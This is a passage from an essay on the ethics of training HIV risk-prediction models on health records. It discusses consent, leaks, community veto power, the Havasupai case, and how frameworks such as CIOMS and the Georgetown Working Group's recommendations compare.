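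The argument also appeals to fairness. Groups missing from the data may get worse care, so two other ethicists, Cassell and Young, argue for a duty to make the data representative. Müller points out that this duty would fall specifically on under-represented groups. Trans women and undocumented immigrants would then have a stronger duty to contribute data than most people, although a leak could hurt them far more.

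The main weakness of the 0.02% figure is that it measures how often data leak, not what happens to people afterwards. Suppose two patients each face a 0.02% chance of a leak. If the first has a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious harm once her data leak, her overall risk is 1 in 5 million. If the second has a violent family and his chance of serious harm is 1 in 5, his overall risk is 1 in 25,000, which is 200 times as high. As Müller notes, the chance of a leak also varies, because some people's records sit in several databases and some databases are badly protected. A count of breaches also leaves out legal transfers, such as much of the Medicaid data that went to the immigration authorities.

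Müller would accept a duty to share only for projects that meet strict conditions. Re-identification must be improbable, the model must be hard to use for discrimination, and the benefits must be likely to reach all citizens. The benefits condition seems too strict, since hardly any medical advance reaches everyone. But an HIV score would fail the discrimination condition almost anywhere. The duty is much more plausible for something like counts of flu cases by region, where sharing has almost no downside for nearly everyone.

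Müller also considers an argument from rescue, which holds that if we must help the victim of a car crash, we must also help build tools that save such victims. The reply is that sharing a record rescues nobody, because a doctor does the rescuing later. That is true, but it does little to refute the argument. Donating blood doesn't directly rescue anyone either, yet many people would call it good, and some would call it a duty. It is harder to call donating a duty when it might endanger the donor.

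### The state as judge

Another argument is that health records are like taxes. On this view, the government may use them for the common good, even in ways that some citizens dislike, because the public paid for the health service that produced them. Müller borrows a reply from another ethicist, Ploug, who argues that a leaked diagnosis cannot be taken back, whereas misused tax money can often be repaid.

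The state can consider future patients, who don't sit on any committee, and it can make misuse of data a crime. But governments have misjudged what people will accept. In 2013 the British NHS launched care.data, which was meant to copy family doctors' records into a central database for research, planning and commercial use. Patients could opt out, but the NHS didn't explain clearly how. According to Müller, many patients avoided medical help or stopped giving their doctors relevant information, and the NHS paused the project a year later after massive protests.

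In an interview, *The Ethics of Our Inquiry*, the law professor Hank Greely recounts how Texas kept about 5 million blood spots taken from newborns without their parents' consent, and how the FBI used them in forensic research. Parents were outraged when they found out, and a lawsuit followed. Texas then passed a law requiring parents' informed consent for research and ordering the destruction of the existing samples. The state lost the collection because it hadn't asked parents, many of whom might have agreed to let it keep the samples.

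A government is a particularly poor judge of a danger it creates. If gay sex is a crime, a health ministry can't credibly promise that the police will never see a list of men at risk of HIV. Even in freer countries, health departments hold HIV data they gathered to track the epidemic. *Predictive analytics in HIV surveillance require new approaches to data ethics* (2022) argues that using such data for prediction calls for new rights and regulation, because patients who accepted the tracking were never asked about being scored by a predictive model.

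### What happened to the Havasupai

The Havasupai are a tribe in the Grand Canyon. More than half of the adults had type 2 diabetes, according to *Designing Inclusive HPV Cancer Vaccines and Increasing Uptake among Native Americans*. In 1989 members of the tribe asked an anthropologist at Arizona State University (ASU) for help. The tribal council authorised a study of whether the tribe's genes were linked to the disease, *Indigenous Peoples’ human genomic sovereignty* reports, and researchers collected blood between 1990 and 1994. Accounts of the numbers differ, but in its lawsuit the tribe counted nearly 400 samples from more than 180 donors, according to *Informed consent process at center of another suit*.

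The consent form covered studies of "the causes of behavioral/medical disorders", but the donors believed they were giving blood for diabetes research. The researchers didn't find a genetic link to diabetes. They then used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration, and shared them with other institutions. In 2003 Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe who had given blood, learned of this at a dissertation presentation, according to *Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities*.

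The Havasupai considered the work on schizophrenia and inbreeding stigmatising, and the migration research contradicted their belief that their people began in the canyon. *Wheels of Justice Grind Slowly for Havasupai Tribe* (Chicago-Kent College of Law, 2009) quotes one member as saying that the researchers "challenged our identity and our origins with our own blood".

A federal judge dismissed the individual tribe members' claims about informed consent. A state trial court then ruled against the plaintiffs, finding that they hadn't followed Arizona's rules on giving notice of a claim. The Arizona Court of Appeals reversed that ruling in *Havasupai Tribe of the Havasupai Reservation v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008), which let the lawsuits go ahead. In 2010 the university's governing board settled. It agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 tribe members and return the blood, according to Stanford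 Law School's *The Havasupai Case and How to Make Consent Forms Better*.

None of these accounts describes a bodily injury from the later studies. The findings were about the tribe, so removing the donors' names would not have prevented the harm. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* makes the same point about any collection that keeps a group's name. Drabiak-Syed (2016), in *Lessons from Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona State University Board of Regents*, argues that researchers should count group, cultural and dignitary harms as risks.

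That is convincing for stigma, which can make people lose jobs and marriages. It is harder to accept when research clashes with religious belief, since many churches would like to block research that contradicts their teaching. But the Havasupai objected to the use of their own blood to study migration without their knowledge, and weren't trying to stop all research on the subject.

The case also counts against leaving the judgement to an expert committee. ASU's institutional review board had approved studies of both diabetes and schizophrenia. Committees are good at catching badly designed studies and unsafe storage, but this board could hardly have known what a study of schizophrenia would mean to the Havasupai unless somebody asked them.

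### Indigenous data governance and the power to refuse

Many Indigenous peoples now claim authority over data about them, as well as over samples and land. The best-known statement of this claim is the CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under these principles, data should benefit the people they describe, and those people should control how others use the data. Researchers should be able to show how their work supports the community and should put its rights and well-being first at every stage.

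Authority to control has the most practical force in the United States, where tribes govern themselves. According to *A workshop considering genetic research and data collection*, many have research codes, their own review boards or community-level ethics reviews. A tribe with such a code could require an HIV team to get its approval before opening any records, before each new use and before publishing. If the tribe refused, the project would stop within the tribe's jurisdiction, even if a university committee had approved it and some tribal members wanted to take part.

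A refusal is easier to enforce when the tribe also holds the records. *Self-Determination in Health Research* explains that since 1975 a federal law has let tribes contract to run their own health services, so a tribe that runs the clinic can decline to hand over the records. Tribes have less power over records held elsewhere. The workshop paper counts about two million enrolled citizens of 574 federally recognised tribes in 2023 and notes that it is less clear how to protect those outside tribal jurisdiction. A Havasupai patient's records at a Phoenix hospital may end up in the hospital's training data without the tribe hearing of the project. In 42 interviews for *Genetic research with Indigenous Peoples*, tribal leaders, researchers and others also described gaps in oversight.

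Refusal also works much better before a project starts than afterwards. The Havasupai got their blood back, but researchers kept what they had learned from it. A team that deletes a tribe's records after training still has a model trained on them, unless it retrains the model without them.

Refusing research can also harm a tribe's members, because a model trained without data from a group may work badly for that group. Indigenous people make up less than 0.05% of the people in genetic research, according to *Perspectives on Genetic Research*. The tribe has to choose between two harms to its own members, and it has a better claim to make that choice than a university does, though a member who wanted the research may fairly feel overruled.

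### What people say when someone asks them

In *Diverse experts' perspectives on ethical issues of using machine learning*, Nichol, Bendavid and colleagues (2021) surveyed experts about a real US-funded project to predict HIV risk in sub-Saharan Africa. The project used public survey data that included people's HIV status, household wealth and the location of their village. The researchers used a modified Delphi method, questioning a panel in several rounds and basing each round on the last. They invited 35 experts in informatics, African public health and bioethics. Twenty-two agreed to take part, of whom 16 answered the first round and 10 answered each of the next two.

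All 16 respondents in the first round rated the danger of stigmatising groups as absolutely essential to consider, and 14 rated individual privacy the same way. They agreed much less on who should have a say. In the last round, more than half thought it critical to involve African data scientists, ethicists, universities and health ministries, but they were split roughly evenly on involving African patients and their families. Most opposed extra reviews by the national ethics committees of the countries concerned. Some thought community members needed to be involved only after the analysis, once an agency planned to act on it.

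The last round had ten people, so "half" means about five, and the split shows little more than disagreement. Three of the five researchers who ran the survey were also investigators on the grant that funded the project. The survey team excluded patients because it wanted expert opinion, so we don't know whether patients would agree that they can wait until the end. Waiting is risky because researchers may by then have published a finding that stigmatises a village.

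*“Used Right, It Can Save Lives”* (Patino-Mateus, Quiroga-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2026), presented at the AIDS 2026 conference, reports interviews by researchers building an HIV prediction model with 20 LGBTQ+ people in Atlanta, eight of whom had HIV. After watching an explanatory video, 11 were moderately or very concerned about using public health data on sexually transmitted infections in such models, and nine had little or no concern. Participants saw value in using the model to direct resources and outreach, but wanted strong privacy protection, openness about how it works, and a link to services that people could actually use. Twelve of the 20 called themselves very familiar with AI, so the group may not have been typical of the people the model would score.

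Health workers see other dangers. In *Integrating artificial intelligence and machine learning in HIV testing interventions*, Jaiteh, Phalane and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten clinic staff, mostly HIV test counsellors, and five programme managers in South Africa's Gauteng province. The interviewees hoped that AI would reduce errors and paperwork and reach people who avoid clinics because of stigma. Some worried about privacy, while others thought existing law could deal with it. One counsellor feared that people who learned at home that they had HIV might react dangerously with nobody there to comfort them.

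*The status of machine learning in HIV testing in South Africa* (Jaiteh, Phalane and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper that appears to draw on the same interviews, found that most frontline staff knew little about this use of machine learning. Their hopes for it are therefore weak evidence that it would work. Neither paper includes patients, and even a counsellor who knows hundreds of patients doesn't face their risks.

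### How often communities help to build the models

In *Building models, building capacity*, Sendak, Young and colleagues (2025) reviewed participation in machine learning for HIV prevention by looking at the main prediction models, which came from New York, California, Massachusetts, Denmark and North Carolina. Expert clinicians had helped choose the data and check the results, but the studies reported minimal involvement of patients or communities. The teams had built all the models under waivers of consent.

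Researchers mostly asked the people concerned for their views in separate studies. In one, from Boston, almost all of the 32 men who have sex with men doubted that a score taken at one moment could capture their risk, because that risk changes with relationships, money and mental health, and depends on what their partners do. This is a useful technical criticism as well as an ethical worry, because it implies that an old score can be wrong, which is another reason to delete it.

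Sendak and colleagues also describe HEROIC, their project to build a model that finds people in Louisiana who could benefit from PrEP. The team held focus groups with members of two community organisations and interviewed 12 clinicians. Community members disliked reducing a person's risk to a number. They wanted someone they trusted to explain the result, list the reasons for it and discuss several ways of preventing HIV. Clinicians suggested that nurses and assistants should be the main users, since they often have the closest relationships with patients. The team revised its plans for how clinics would use the model, but it was still developing the model and had no results for patients.

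Community involvement can make a model more relevant without making it safer. Participants also recommended including data on sexual behaviour, unstable housing and the risks that people's partners take. The team couldn't do so, because medical records don't capture these things well. Adding them might improve the predictions, but a leak would then expose more about each patient and something about partners who had never been consulted.

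### Who speaks for a community?

Members of a community can disagree. In the Atlanta interviews, 11 people were worried and nine were not. Sendak and colleagues cite focus groups in New York in which 57 men who have sex with men thought a prediction tool could benefit others but not themselves. The men thought it would be most useful for marginalised people, such as those with unstable housing or substance use disorders. A team that treated this as community approval would be relying on men who expected the tool to flag other people.

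The people who speak for a group are often its professionals. In *Queer In AI* (2023), Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues, who are organisers of the advocacy group they study, argue that no person or committee can represent all queer people. The group has about 870 members in more than 47 countries, and its leadership is deliberately decentralised. But about 64% of members work or study in academia and 21% work in industry. Organisers from Turkey, Colombia and India said that much queer activism there focuses on survival and basic rights. Members can give a hospital excellent advice on how a model might out its patients, but most of them don't live like the patients with the most to lose.

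Large organisations have a similar advantage, because researchers already know them. Both of HEROIC's community partners were affiliated with one of the universities leading the project. The long relationship probably made people more willing to speak openly, but a charity that depends on a university may find it hard to refuse the university's next project. International guidance also relies on small panels, such as the 18-member working group behind the O'Neill Institute's (2025) recommendations.

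Some groups, such as people who inject drugs or people who have thought about suicide, have no recognised body like a tribal council to represent them. In a country that punishes gay sex, even a meeting to choose representatives could show the police whom to target. Organisations can still ask people in dangerous places what they want. *Community Resilience Amid an Anti‐LGBT Backlash in Côte d'Ivoire* (Keipo, Anoma and colleagues, 2026) reports that during a wave of anti-LGBT violence there in 2024, the organisation Espace Confiance consulted 107 people through an online survey and ten focus groups. The organisation also arranged home delivery of HIV medicines and tests so that people didn't have to risk travelling. But taking part in a consultation doesn't give people the authority to accept a danger on behalf of everyone else in their group.

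### Advice, shared design and veto

"Community involvement" can mean very different amounts of power.

| | What the community does | Who has the last word | Example for an HIV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Comments on the researchers' plans | The researchers | A focus group asks clinics not to send letters |
| Shared design | Helps to choose the question, the data and the use | Both, by agreement | Residents and researchers choose between a score and an evening clinic |
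| Veto | Stops the project or a particular use | The community | A tribe refuses to let a team link its records |

Ovalle and colleagues use "participation washing" to describe projects that take people's labour or approval but give them no influence. Advice is the easiest form of participation to misuse like this, because a team can hold a focus group and change nothing. Advice can still matter, as it did when HEROIC changed its plans, but HEROIC's leaders were already willing to listen and its funder required community engagement.

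Shared design has a good precedent in HIV research. Sendak and colleagues describe how people with HIV taught themselves the science of clinical trials and won seats at the US National Institutes of Health and drug companies, where they influenced which drugs researchers tested and how. This is evidence that patients can handle technical decisions, but none of these studies measured whether sharing the design of a prediction model reduces leaks or false alarms.

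Letting patients veto a project changes its risks most directly, because a linked file can't leak if the records are never linked, but it also removes the benefits. A narrower veto would often be enough. Patients could allow an HIV model but forbid the hospital to store its scores, or to use them for anything except offering tests and PrEP.

However much power a community has, a majority vote can hide serious harm to a few people, just as an average can. Suppose 1,000 patients vote on an HIV score, and a leak could expose 50 of them to violence. The other 950 could reasonably approve it by a huge margin. Those 50 need a private way to opt out without giving a reason, and the hospital should leave their records out of the research file altogether, because a list of people who opted out could itself put them in danger.

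## What do existing frameworks tell researchers to do?

A team that wants to build an HIV score without endangering its patients can draw on plenty of published advice, but very little of it is legally binding. Most of the advice concerns drug trials or medical AI in general, so the team has to work out how it applies to HIV records. The main exception is a set of recommendations on HIV data that a working group led from Georgetown University published in May 2024.

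### General rules for research and for medical AI

CIOMS's *International ethical guidelines for health-related research involving humans* (2016) apply to research on health records as well as on people's bodies. According to *Revised CIOMS International Ethical Guidelines* (2016), CIOMS chose the term "health-related" because "biomedical" would have left out research on health data. A team that trains a model on hospital files must therefore follow the same guidelines as one that tests a drug.

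CIOMS requires a study to have enough social value to justify its risks, especially when the participants can't benefit. Even a rigorous study has no social value if earlier research has already answered its question, so a team proposing another HIV model should explain what the existing ones can't do. Researchers must also respect participants' rights and welfare, whatever the study's social value.

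CIOMS requires research in poor communities, including those in rich countries, to respond to local health needs. A company that trained an HIV model on Malawian records mainly to sell it to hospitals in London would break this rule. CIOMS also lets an ethics committee waive consent for research on stored data, but only if the study would be impracticable without the waiver, has important social value, and poses no more than minimal risk to the participants or their group.

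These guidelines are ten years old, and a replacement doesn't seem close. CIOMS's *Newsletter # 54* (2026) reports the progress of two working groups, both on the safety of medicines. The World Medical Association has been revising its Declaration of Taipei, which covers health databases. The Diocese of Hallam's *Health data* mentions a meeting at the Vatican that contributed to the revision.

The World Health Organization (WHO) published guidance on AI for health in 2021, with six principles that include protecting autonomy, promoting safety and ensuring equity. In 2024 it added guidance on large multimodal models, which can work with text, images and other kinds of data, and recommended independent audits of the widely used ones. Nichol, Youssef and colleagues found in *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials* that such guidance promotes responsible development but gives less direction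 on how to judge a trial of autonomous AI as research on people. An HIV research team could use WHO's principles to list its concerns but would still have to decide for itself whether to open the records.

National guidance can be more practical. In 2023 the Indian Council of Medical Research issued guidelines on AI in research and healthcare, with ten principles and a section on ethics review. Under these, ethics committees should consider bias, privacy and possible stigma as well as the science. According to *Developing a Framework for Self-regulatory Governance in Healthcare AI Research*, South Korean guidance divides a project into six stages and puts a preliminary ethics review before the team creates its dataset. That is the right time to review an HIV project, because linking the files creates much of the danger.

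Tiffin and colleagues wrote their advice for lower-income countries, drawing on their work in South Africa and India. For beneficence, they say a project's benefits must be demonstrable and fairly distributed, and must "substantially outweigh" the possible harm from a breach or misuse of the data.

### Advice for people who build and review models

*A Research Ethics Framework for the Clinical Translation of Healthcare Machine Learning* (McCradden, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) divides research into three stages: exploratory work on existing data, a silent period, and a prospective evaluation in the clinic. This fits the HIV score well, because patients face different risks at each stage. But *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review that found no formal guidance for silent evaluations in health care and wide variation in how teams report them. A hospital running an HIV score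 silently would therefore have to decide for itself how long to watch before acting.

The journal that published the framework printed several responses to it. Some critics thought existing ethical and regulatory solutions did too little for communities at higher risk from biased models, according to the NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *Ethics Core Members Pen Guest Editorial for AJOB Focus on Machine Learning* (2022).

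Chen and colleagues, who first posted their five-step pipeline in 2020, concentrate on that problem. They want teams to examine harms group by group, disclose imbalances in their data, and write down the model's goals in advance, including whether anyone should build it. They also describe how California reduced racial disparities in severe bleeding around childbirth by having staff weigh blood-soaked sponges, which made treatment more consistent. They suggest that models could learn consistent rules like this one, though the example also shows that a simple measurement can sometimes reduce disparities without using patients' medical histories.

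Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their pipeline leaves out consent and privacy, so a team could follow all of their recommendations and still keep 50,000 home addresses in the training file.

The newest tool for American committees is the *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025), which the Harvard-affiliated MRCT Center wrote with WCG, a company that reviews research. It turns the federal rules into seven questions. Reviewers sensibly ask whether anyone has analysed the AI's risks before they decide whether the study is exempt. But the first two questions are whether the project counts as research and whether it involves human subjects, so the review of an HIV model trained on records without names would usually end before anyone asked about risk.

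### The Georgetown recommendations

The Working Group on the Ethical Use of Novel HIV Data and Analytics had 18 members, including officials from the health ministries of Mozambique and South Africa, staff of WHO, CDC and Google, HIV doctors, computer scientists, ethicists and advocates for people with HIV. They represented six countries, four of them in southern Africa. The Gates Foundation funded the work, and the group met online for three workshops of three half-days each.

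This mix gave the group practical knowledge that most ethics panels lack, such as how police come to ask for a charity's data. But only two of the 18 are listed under advocacy organisations, and none under an organisation of sex workers or people who inject drugs. The group itself warns against relying too heavily on a community's professionals.

Besides the dating app, the phone network and the project on doctors' notes, the group discussed two other invented projects. In one, a health authority would search public Twitter posts for signs of risky sex and map where the posts came from. In the other, a charity that texts patients reminders to take their HIV medicine would use read receipts and medical records to predict who was about to stop taking it. This second project might discourage patients from signing up for reminders that help them.

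From these discussions the group drew seven conditions.

| Condition | What the Working Group wants | Example for an HIV score |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics from the start | Teams consider intrusion, leaks and political misuse while they are still choosing an idea | The team compares the score with an evening clinic before it requests any records |
| Community involvement | The people affected share decisions, from the first design to a possible closure | Patients help to decide whether clinics may store scores |
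| Value-centred machine learning | Teams prefer models that people can understand, measure bias, and use only models they can audit | The hospital rejects a commercial model whose maker won't describe its training data |
| Data protection and governance | An independent board controls access and plans for deletion | The board can refuse a ministry's request for names |
| Ethics committee review | A committee reviews research that links personal data to other sensitive data, including data a model generates | The committee considers the scores as well as the records |
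| Evaluation of the programme | Someone compares the planned service with less intrusive ones before adopting it | The clinic first tests whether offering PrEP to everybody works as well |
| Public disclosure | Organisations tell the public what they collect, why, and with what results | Clinics announce the score openly |

The demand to evaluate the programme adds most to American practice, where oversight usually ends once a tool enters routine care. The Working Group notes that research is time-limited and normally involves people who have agreed to take part. A programme may score a whole population indefinitely, usually without asking for consent, and the scores are used to make decisions. It makes little sense to review a study of volunteers closely but not the national programme that follows.

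The group also lists what a proposal should disclose, including where the data come from, who will hold them, what labels the model will assign to people, and who will receive the results and in what form. This list is valuable because a committee can't weigh a danger that the proposal leaves out.

The group thinks developers should consider giving up some accuracy for a machine-learning model that people can understand. In the earlier invented example, a model that found 100 future HIV cases prevented ten infections. If a simpler model found 90, it would prevent nine, and one more person would catch HIV. That trade-off might be justified if the simpler model let a clinic notice that it was failing women. The group doesn't explain how to decide when the loss of accuracy is too great.

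### "Do not collect if you cannot protect"

The Working Group calls this a core principle of data ethics, but admits that no protection is perfect and that some data are important enough to justify a trade-off. More dangerous data need stronger protection, so a list of HIV scores needs far better protection than a count of clinic visits. A team that can't protect its data to the required standard has a weaker case for collecting them. The prospect of preventing more infections shouldn't excuse a database that is easy to break into.

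Whether a team can protect its data depends on how easily the state can obtain it, as well as on the team's software. Suppose two hospitals store the same HIV file with the same encryption, one in a country where courts regularly refuse police requests for medical records and the other in a country where the interior ministry can seize any server. Only the first hospital can protect the file, but a committee that checks passwords and firewalls without asking about police access would approve both.

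The rule would deny the model to patients in the second country, who may need HIV prevention most. That is a loss, but a smaller one than it seems, because a clinic can often help without keeping a list. A nurse could ask a few questions during a visit, offer PrEP, and record nothing about the patient's sex life. The rule would still lead to deaths if a model could identify people whom these conversations would miss.

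What counts as collecting is also somewhat unclear, since a hospital already holds its patients' records. The group also worries about the labels a model creates, so the sensible reading is that a hospital shouldn't link files or generate scores it can't protect, even if it collected the original records years ago for good reasons.

### Is research wrong if its programme would be?

The Working Group asks committees to consider the programme that a study is meant to serve. It concludes, based on the study's social value, that the research is probably unjustified if the programme would be. The phone-network study would expose volunteers' movements to build a tool for scoring every phone in the country. If nobody should use that tool, the study loses the main benefit that was supposed to justify the volunteers' risk.

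The word "probably" is necessary because results can be useful in ways the team didn't plan. The phone study might find that long-distance travel strongly predicts HIV risk, and the health ministry could then put testing vans at bus stations without scoring anyone. A negative result could be useful too. But almost any project could claim that some harmless use will turn up, so a team that relies on this defence should name the acceptable use in advance and collect only the data that use requires.

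American committees would find this advice awkward to follow, because federal rules bar them from counting long-range effects among a study's risks. Funders and hospitals are not barred from doing so. The Working Group advises funders to require a formal ethics risk assessment with every full proposal, which may be easier in the United States than relying on committees.

### Data and models with an end date

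The Working Group suggests building datasets to be destroyed once they have served their purpose. It also asks whether the team could retire a model on a fixed date instead of keeping it indefinitely. Deleting the data doesn't remove every danger, because someone who steals the model can run it on other people's records. An old model may also have stopped working. Chen and colleagues describe models that became much less accurate when a hospital merely changed its record system.

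Other good advice favors keeping data. The checklist by Tiffin and colleagues includes frequent backups, a long-term storage plan and a structure that makes data easy to share. It also tells researchers to explain to participants when the data will be destroyed, but every backup is another copy that someone has to find and delete. The Working Group's conditions also conflict, since it wants regular audits, and an auditor can't check whom a model missed if the records are gone.

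Different end dates for different parts of the project would ease this conflict. The dates below are invented.

| What the team holds | When it goes | Why the team keeps it until then |
|---|---|---|
| Home addresses | Before training | To match the files, if names aren't enough |
| Key that links codes to names, held outside the team | After 12 months | To match scores with later HIV tests |
| Individual scores | After 12 months | To check whom the model missed |
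| Training records | After 24 months | To repeat the audit and correct mistakes |
| The model | After 36 months, unless a new review renews it | To help clinics offer PrEP |

Under this schedule, a list of scores exists for a year, which is too long in a country where the police might demand it next month.

Patients could also set some of the end dates. Seringa, Cordeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical integration of patient-reported outcomes and digital biomarkers in AI healthcare models*, favour forms of consent that let people choose when their data expire. However, a hospital has to keep these promises years after the original team has left. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire their models in practice. An end date is more useful if a named person has the authority to switch the model off and must report doing so.

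### Where the advice conflicts

The table compares six frameworks on five questions that an HIV team would need to answer.

| Framework | Whose harms count? | What proof of benefit? | What would rule a project out? | Who decides? | When must it stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIOMS | Participants and their groups | Enough social value to justify the risks | Too little social value, or disregard for participants' rights | Ethics committee | No set date for a model |
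| WHO | Patients and the public | Safety and efficacy for a defined use | No single test | Governments, developers and health services | When a tool doesn't work and nobody can fix it |
| McCradden and colleagues | Patients at each stage | Results from old data, a silent period and a clinical study | Poor results before clinical use | Ethics committee | The gaps between stages offer stopping points |
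| Chen and colleagues | Groups of patients | Good results for each group | No fixed bar | Mainly developers, with clinicians, patients and advocates | No set date; audits continue |
| Tiffin and colleagues | Participants and their communities | Benefits that substantially outweigh harms | Benefits that are too small or unfairly distributed | Ethics reviewers, and committees that control access to data | Data go on a date participants know in advance |
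| Working Group | Participants, everyone scored, and their groups | Strong social value from a programme under active consideration | Data nobody can protect, a model nobody can audit, or an unjustified programme | Committees, funders and communities | When the programme no longer needs the data or model |

One of the sharpest conflicts is over consent. The Working Group reached a strong consensus that all five of its invented projects needed informed consent, including one in which researchers planned to use doctors' notes without names and ask only the health authorities for permission. CIOMS would let an ethics committee waive consent for such a study if the risk was minimal, and American rules might not require a committee at all. Yet the Working Group doubts whether people can understand what a model might infer about them, and it offers no solution. It does suggest asking for consent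 again from time to time, since people's circumstances change. For example, a man who agreed while he was single may feel differently once he is living with a violent partner.

The frameworks also disagree about exploratory work, in which researchers search data for ideas worth testing. McCradden and colleagues allow it, but the Working Group rejects "research for research's sake" with HIV data and wants every study to test a programme that someone is actively considering. The Working Group has the stronger case when the data could get people arrested, and a team could often explore less dangerous data instead.

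The frameworks mostly describe how much benefit justifies how much harm in qualitative terms. CIOMS wants risks "appropriately balanced" against benefits, Tiffin and colleagues want benefits that substantially outweigh harms, and Seringa and colleagues want strong evidence that benefits exceed risks. The invented dating app described earlier flagged 5,000 people and averted 14 infections. If there is a 4% chance of a leak, and one in 20 exposed people would then suffer a serious harm, the expected number of serious harms is 5,000 × 0.04 × 0.05 = 10. The benefits therefore outweigh the harms if an infection and a serious harm count equally, but it is unclear whether they do so "substantially". The team also couldn't supply strong evidence either way, because nobody really knows the chance of a leak.

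Nichol and colleagues asked a panel of 14 specialists to discuss a trial in which AI screened young people with diabetes for eye disease. Several said too much was unknown to analyze the risks and benefits properly. One answered that unknown risks are a major reason for doing clinical studies. That is a good answer for an eye test, because doctors can catch a mistake at a later examination, but it works less well for HIV data, because nobody can reverse a leak.

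These frameworks' prohibitions will therefore help an HIV team more than their advice on weighing benefits against harms. A committee can check fairly easily whether anyone outside the company can audit a model, or whether a clinic has agreed to act on the model's flags. It can refuse a project if either condition is not met, without deciding how many prevented infections would outweigh one murder.

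### Do researchers follow any of this?

Critics of AI ethics complain that principles are too general to change what people do. For example, a team that stores patients' addresses and a team that deletes them can both sincerely claim to be minimising harm. Researchers may also give little thought to benefits and harms. *Ethical Responsibility in Medical AI* (Martinho, Sobreiro and colleagues, 2026) sorted 187 papers by their main ethical theme. About a third were mostly about transparency, and only about 3% about beneficence and non-maleficence. These figures are only a rough guide, because the review selected papers by counting keywords and a paper on transparency may well discuss harm too.

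Even a precise rule can fail in a busy clinic. South Africa's MomConnect service sends health messages to pregnant women, and its registration form includes a consent question. Tiffin and colleagues report that in 2016 more than half of registrations were made on a device other than the woman's own phone. Staff often wrote the details on paper and entered them later in batches, so nobody can confirm that those women agreed. An ethics committee reading the plan would have seen the consent question and been satisfied. Tiffin and colleagues propose texting each woman on her own phone and registering only those who reply yes.

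People can defend frameworks without claiming that a document is enough. In the subtitle of *A Framework to Evaluate Ethical Considerations with ML-HCA Applications*, Char, Abramoff and Feudtner call such a framework valuable and even necessary, "but never comprehensive". Principles can also become rules. The Belmont Report could not stop a study, but the Common Rule built on it, and American review committees can now refuse studies with unreasonable risks.

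Institutions have also begun to adopt the newer advice. Longo and colleagues report that several academic medical centres have written a three-stage review of AI research into their policies, and the MRCT Center borrowed its stages from the same source. WHO's guidance on clinical trials includes elements of CIOMS's work, according to CIOMS's *Newsletter 48* (2024). This is evidence that institutions adopt frameworks, but it does not show that patients are safer.

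The Working Group's best example of restraint is the Malawian team that gave up mapping crowds from phone records. But the team used its own good judgement, since it made the decision before the recommendations existed. The Working Group also says that few committees have the expertise to review this kind of research, and that the shortage is especially serious in many sub-Saharan African countries, so committees may be unable to apply its advice. It recommends training and outside consultants, which a small committee may not be able to afford.

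The evaluation of Stanford's ethics review is better evidence that researchers changed their plans. That review controlled their funding, which is some reason to expect the Working Group's advice to funders to have more effect than another list of principles. A funder could test this cheaply by comparing proposals from before and after it required an ethics risk assessment, and counting how many teams had dropped the addresses, set an end date, or found a clinic willing to use the result.
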